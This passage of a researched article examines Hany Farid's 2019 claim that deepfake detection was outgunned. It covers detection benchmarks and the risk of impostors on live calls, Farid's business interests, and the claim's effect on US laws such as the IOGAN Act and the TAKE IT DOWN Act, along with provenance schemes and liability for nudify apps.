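But this advantage may not last. LTX 2.3 was the fastest of the three, yet it produced the clips that people found hardest to recognise as fake, so faster models aren't always less realistic. It would still have to become 36 times faster to keep up with a call, and the impostor would also need to control the face, but Farid says the technology keeps getting better, faster and cheaper. Calls are also compressed, which hides the traces that many detectors need.

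False alarms are another difficulty. Farid says that people will ignore a detector that keeps flagging real colleagues, as they ignore car alarms. A detector that checked a real person every five seconds and was wrong 1% of the time would raise about seven false alarms an hour. Combining evidence over several minutes could prevent most of them, but it would also give an impostor several minutes to persuade someone to transfer money. Farid has good reasons for putting live calls first, but there is little public evidence. Raza's survey found no papers about catching a fake during a live call.

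### Is detection still outnumbered?

Detection is now a business, which it barely was in 2019. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven suppliers, including Reality Defender, Pindrop and Hive. Farid's company, GetReal, started in 2022 by analysing files and now sells a product that monitors calls on Teams, Zoom and WebEx. Academics have stayed interested too. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* drew 337 participants, fewer than Facebook's contest but a good number for the first year of a specialised event.

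Nobody seems to have published reliable totals for staff or funding on either side, so the ratio of 100 to 1 can't be updated. Six companies, including Google, Alibaba and Tencent, released the seven generators in DF26 within nine months, and detection firms very probably can't match what those companies spend.

The imbalance is easier to see in training data. Detection researchers need fresh fakes from every important generator, but they may not have the right to use them. Shykula and colleagues made their commercial clips through Higgsfield, a paid platform whose terms forbid training detectors on the clips, so other researchers can use them to find a detector's failures but not to fix them. Access to the generators would solve this problem, but hiring more people would not.

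### What Farid stands to gain

Farid has a financial interest in how people see this problem. In *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, Maiberg (2026) names him as a co-founder of GetReal, and the podcast *The Story* calls him GetReal's chief science officer. In 2019 he was advising Truepic, a company that verifies photographs.

GetReal cannot explain Farid's original warning, because the company was founded three years later. Truepic is a more plausible influence, because it vouches for authentic pictures and benefits when people believe that nobody can reliably spot fakes. But Farid's complaint about being outgunned also suited him as an academic who wanted more support for his field, and neither motive makes the complaint false.

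Farid sells detection, so saying that detection alone will fail is awkward for him, but some of his other claims could help his business. A company that buys GetReal's product has to believe that its employees can't trust their eyes, and Farid now says he can't trust his own. His prediction that live calls will come first also favours the market that GetReal has entered. He told Scientific American that its product analyses calls "with very high fidelity", but gave no error rates.

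His interests therefore matter more for his optimism about live calls than for his pessimism about detecting fake files. The teams behind DF26 and the other two 2026 benchmarks reached gloomy conclusions about files without relying on his word, and BitMind published a poor result for its own product. The optimism about live calls has no such support yet, and an independent test of GetReal's error rates would be the obvious way to provide it.

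## Did the warning change laws or research funding?

There is no good evidence that Farid's 100-to-1 remark changed any law or research budget, but Farid has had some influence. In September 2019 he asked Congress to fund detection as generously as synthesis. He later worked on early versions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, but he now calls the law "terrible".

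### The hearing a day later

Farid's "We are outgunned" quotation cannot have prompted the House Intelligence Committee's hearing on deepfakes. The hearing took place on 13 June 2019, the day after Harwell's story appeared, but the committee had issued a press release about it on 7 June, according to a footnote in *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), the Senate Commerce Committee's report on a later bill. At least one journalist connected the quotation with the hearing. Tangermann put it directly under the headline of *Congress Is Officially Freaking Out About Deepfakes*.

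Farid did not testify at the House Intelligence Committee's 2019 hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*. The chairman, Adam Schiff, played a CNN clip about Farid's research in which the comedian Kate McKinnon appears with Senator Elizabeth Warren's face. Schiff had also given Harwell an interview, so he probably knew of Farid's quotation, but none of the opening statements included the ratio.

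David Doermann, who had started DARPA's Media Forensics programme (MediFor), came closest to Farid's claim when he said there were "orders of magnitude more manipulators than detectors". He was talking about people who manipulate media, not everyone who works on synthesis. Both men specialised in a small field and had a similar impression of the imbalance, and nothing suggests that one took it from the other.

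The other witnesses disagreed about what to do. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, wanted more funding for detection. He also thought the government should track the progress of synthesis by reading research papers and code, which might have produced a measurement to compare with Farid's guess. Danielle Citron, the law professor who helped to coin "liar's dividend", doubted that platforms would ever be able to filter out deepfakes in advance. She wanted Congress to change Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Only platforms with reasonable moderation practices would keep that protection. Farid began closer to Clark's position and has since moved towards Citron's.

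### A request for equal funding

Farid testified to a House Science subcommittee on 26 September 2019. In his written statement for the hearing, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, he said that "significantly more researchers" worked on synthesis than on detection, but gave no ratio. The first of his four recommendations was that funding agencies spend at least as much on detecting fakes as on the computer vision and graphics programmes that had made synthesis possible. Taken literally, this was a huge request, because those fields also serve medicine, robotics and film.

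Some members already agreed with Farid before he spoke. Frank Lucas, the full committee's senior Republican, said in advance of the testimony that synthesis was developing at a speed and scale that "dwarfs" detection, and that Congress had to help level the playing field. The House Science Committee's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020), the record of the hearing, also shows that the committee had approved a bill on detection research the day before. Farid's testimony came too late to influence that vote, though it may have helped the bill later.

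Members also saw a demonstration of how cheap deepfakes had become, which may well have impressed them more than a ratio did. Siwei Lyu had made a deepfake of Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, cheering for Navy's football team against Army's. He used a one-minute YouTube clip of Waltz and about $3,000 worth of equipment, and the computer took eight hours.

### DARPA's programmes and the prize

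Lyu told the subcommittee that DARPA was paying for most detection research, chiefly through MediFor. That programme cannot have resulted from Farid's remark, because Doermann started it after joining DARPA in late 2013 and had left the agency by the June hearing. He said it was meant to help analysts who could not keep up with the manipulated media that adversaries were producing.

In August 2019 DARPA invited proposals for a successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Its researchers would look for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, and try to work out where a fake came from and whether its maker meant harm. The invitation came two months after Farid's remark, but the remark probably did not prompt it, because DARPA was extending work it had already begun. The agency spent tens of millions of dollars on the two programmes.

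In the defence act for 2020, which became law in December 2019, Congress allowed the Director of National Intelligence to award up to $5 million in prizes for technology that automatically detects machine-manipulated media. It also ordered a report on how foreign governments might use deepfakes. Both provisions fit Farid's concerns, but they also fit those of Schiff, Doermann and Clint Watts, a disinformation researcher who had warned the June hearing about Russia and China.

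### What the IOGAN Act paid for

The House passed the Science Committee's bill in December 2019, but the one that became law, on 23 December 2020, was a similar Senate bill. The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), or IOGAN Act, gave two agencies three main duties:

- The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, must support work on manipulated media. This may include detection tools, watermarks and ways of educating the public.
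- NIST, the standards agency, must support research into measurements and standards for examining synthetic media.
- Within a year, both had to report to Congress on whether they could work with private companies on detection.

The act authorised no sum of money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $6 million from 2020 to 2025, if Congress later appropriated it, and the Senate Commerce Committee published the estimate. Nearly all of this was for ten new employees at NIST, whose pay, at $175,000 each a year, comes to $5.25 million over three years. The report to Congress would cost less than $500,000. The office expected no significant cost at NSF, because NSF was already funding the required research.

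The IOGAN Act added deepfake detection to federal law but provided very little new money, and it did nothing to close the gap between funding for detection and funding for synthesis. Its findings, including that there are "gaps" in the research needed to build detection tools, were still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§9201 Findings*.

### Who cited Farid?

Congressional committees write reports to justify their bills, so these are a natural place to look for evidence that the ratio persuaded legislators. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the IOGAN Act cites the June hearing, Facebook's detection contest and DARPA's work, but mentions neither Farid nor his ratio.

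On 9 July 2019, less than four weeks after Farid's remark, Senator Rob Portman introduced a bill that would make the Department of Homeland Security report on deepfakes every year. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's report on the bill, *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), relies mainly on Watts for its account of the danger. It also cites a Washington Post article from 12 June, the day the Post published Farid's quotation, but it is a different article, about a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg. LegiScan's *US SB2065* (2019) shows that the Senate passed the bill that October. Congress put a similar requirement into the defence act for 2021.

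Congress would probably have done much the same without Farid, because so many people were making the same complaint in 2019. His phrase may still have helped make the problem feel urgent, since legislators don't cite everything that influences them.

### From detection to provenance

By 2024, official advice matched Farid's view that detection was not enough. *Combating Deepfakes* (2024), a short assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that detectors had limited effectiveness in real-world conditions. It added that identifying a deepfake is not enough to prevent abuse, since the fake may continue to spread. GAO lists as its sources a technical review and guidance from three security agencies, so it appears to have reached this view without drawing on Farid's work.

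Doermann had taken a similar position at a House hearing in November 2023. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*, he said that even an algorithm that was right 99.9% of the time would produce an almost prohibitive number of false alarms on a large platform.

Farid had offered Congress an alternative in 2019, a provenance system in which software in the camera calculates a unique code from a recording, signs it cryptographically and stores it on a secure server or a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly alter. Anyone who finds a copy online can check it against the stored code for changes. Farid said this could work at the scale of the internet, and disclosed his paid work for Truepic.

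Provenance software never has to recognise a fake, so it avoids the arms race over telltale flaws. But people need the right camera software, and platforms have to check the codes and show the results. Until nearly everyone takes part, a missing record is little help in judging whether a video is real. Even a valid record doesn't help much against a false caption. At the 2023 hearing, Sam Gregory of Witness also warned that governments could misuse provenance for surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A file that reveals its origin could endanger someone filming police violence.

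Farid later extended the idea to the fakes themselves. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Farid (2024) said that every AI generator should follow the standard of C2PA, a provenance coalition. The generator would attach a record to each file, hide a watermark in it and keep a fingerprint, so that a platform could still identify the file if somebody removed the record. He conceded that this was not infallible, and that one company can release a powerful generator without safeguards, which leaves society "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator".

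The European Union's AI Act has since made marking AI-generated content a legal duty. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it was watermarking text from its Claude models to comply. Mike Masnick, in a post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, objected that the law addressed a threat that had never really materialised, and that the burden would fall mostly on people who use AI properly. His objection is stronger for text than for video, where the threat has materialised.

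### Farid's list for the Senate

Farid's 2024 testimony covers the whole chain of people and companies that help a harmful deepfake reach its audience. He was particularly concerned with non-consensual intimate images and fraud.

| Who | What Farid wanted from them |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Consider possible misuse before publishing work or releasing code |
| Companies that make generators | Mark the output, block abusive requests and verify customers' identities |
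| Social media platforms | Share a database of known intimate images to stop people reposting them |
| Advertisers | Refuse to let their ads appear beside abusive material |
| Payment firms | Drop services that mainly host or produce it |
| Hosting and network companies | Take more responsibility for the sites they serve |
| Congress | Reform Section 230 and replace the patchwork of state laws |

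None of these recommendations includes more money for detection research, which had been first on his list in 2019. When people asked how they could tell real from fake themselves, he told them they could do nothing, because any flaw he taught them to spot would soon disappear.

Farid had some evidence that pressure on companies works. He cited payment firms that forced changes at Pornhub and at Backpage, a classified-ad site that enabled sex trafficking, by refusing to serve them. Cloudflare, a network company, eventually dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer, though he admitted that such groups move to other services. Such pressure should work best against businesses that need customers and card payments. It would do little about a teenager who makes fakes at home with free software, and it lets a few large companies decide which lawful sites can stay online.

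The hearing's chairman, John Hickenlooper, was more interested in bills. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he mentions the COPIED Act, which would increase federal research on detecting synthetic content, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025.

### Why Farid dislikes the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The act makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission can fine them $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This is the federal law with the closest known connection to Farid, but it hardly depends on detection. It covers real and fake images alike, so a platform mostly doesn't need to know whether an image is a deepfake.

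Farid told Scientific American that he had worked on early versions with Citron and another law professor, Mary Anne Franks, and that it was "a pretty good law when it started". He objects to the final version for four reasons:

1. It does not hold the maker of a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, accountable.
2. Forty-eight hours is far too long, given how quickly posts spread.
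3. Victims still have to find the images and send the notices.
4. There is no penalty for false reports, so he expects people to use the law as a weapon.

The first objection is the most serious, since one app can produce images faster than victims can report them. The second is weaker here than for political fakes. An intimate image can harm its victim for as long as it stays online, so removing it after two days still helps a great deal. The second and fourth objections also conflict, because a platform with less time to act has less time to check whether a report is honest.

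Even the act's defenders have reservations. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, calls the act a "monumental step" because it makes individual creators criminally liable and sets rules for platforms, but finds its wording ambiguous and its exceptions too narrow. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) also considers it a step in the right direction, but warns that an exemption for people who publish intimate images of themselves could protect some who act in bad faith. Neither answers Farid's complaint about the makers of nudify apps.

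Free-speech critics share Farid's worry about false reports, but he wants a stronger law that penalizes such reports, while they want one that reaches less speech. According to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, the act's short deadline will encourage platforms to remove whatever people report, including lawful images. The act adds to this incentive because, as Perkins Coie notes, it protects platforms that remove an image but not those that decide a report is invalid. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the provisions on images of minors discard limits that have kept older child-abuse laws constitutional.

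### Suing the toolmakers

Farid's preferred remedy is to let victims sue a company that knew or should have known its product would cause harm, as they can over a dangerous physical product. He argues that Section 230 most likely doesn't protect generative AI companies, because their own systems create the images. For social media, he thinks Congress would have to change the law.

In a reply to Farid about child-abuse images, Techdirt's *Whose job is it to provide consequences when someone breaks the law?* argues that the criminal justice system should punish offenders, and that pressing technology companies to prevent every crime will push them into excessive surveillance. One answer, which Citron gave in 2019, is that prosecutors must first find the offender and have jurisdiction over them. The surveillance objection is a good one for social media, because a platform that could be sued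 over any user's deepfake would have to screen everyone's uploads and would raise false alarms. The maker of a nudify app doesn't need to screen uploads to know what its product is for. Farid's case for liability is therefore much stronger against toolmakers than against platforms.

People have sued Elon Musk's company xAI over non-consensual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Techdirt's *csam* page. Minnesota has banned nudification tools. xAI challenged the ban, but a judge ruled against the company in September 2026, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, so the ruling may not settle whether the ban is constitutional. Masnick, on Techdirt's *nudification* page, thinks the ban is unconstitutional because it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even when the person consents.

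In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized several websites that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot reported in *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing websites follows Farid's advice to go after infrastructure more closely than removing images one at a time does.

Congress is considering a broader bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over AI replicas of their voice and likeness. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) says the bill would require platforms to monitor for such replicas and make them liable for up to $750,000 per work. On the day of the vote, Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that the Judiciary Committee had approved what appears to be the same bill, though some senators had concerns about free speech. To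 comply, platforms would need software that can find replicas of a particular person among all their uploads. The bill could therefore create far more demand for detection than the IOGAN Act did, but it would not itself make detectors more effective.
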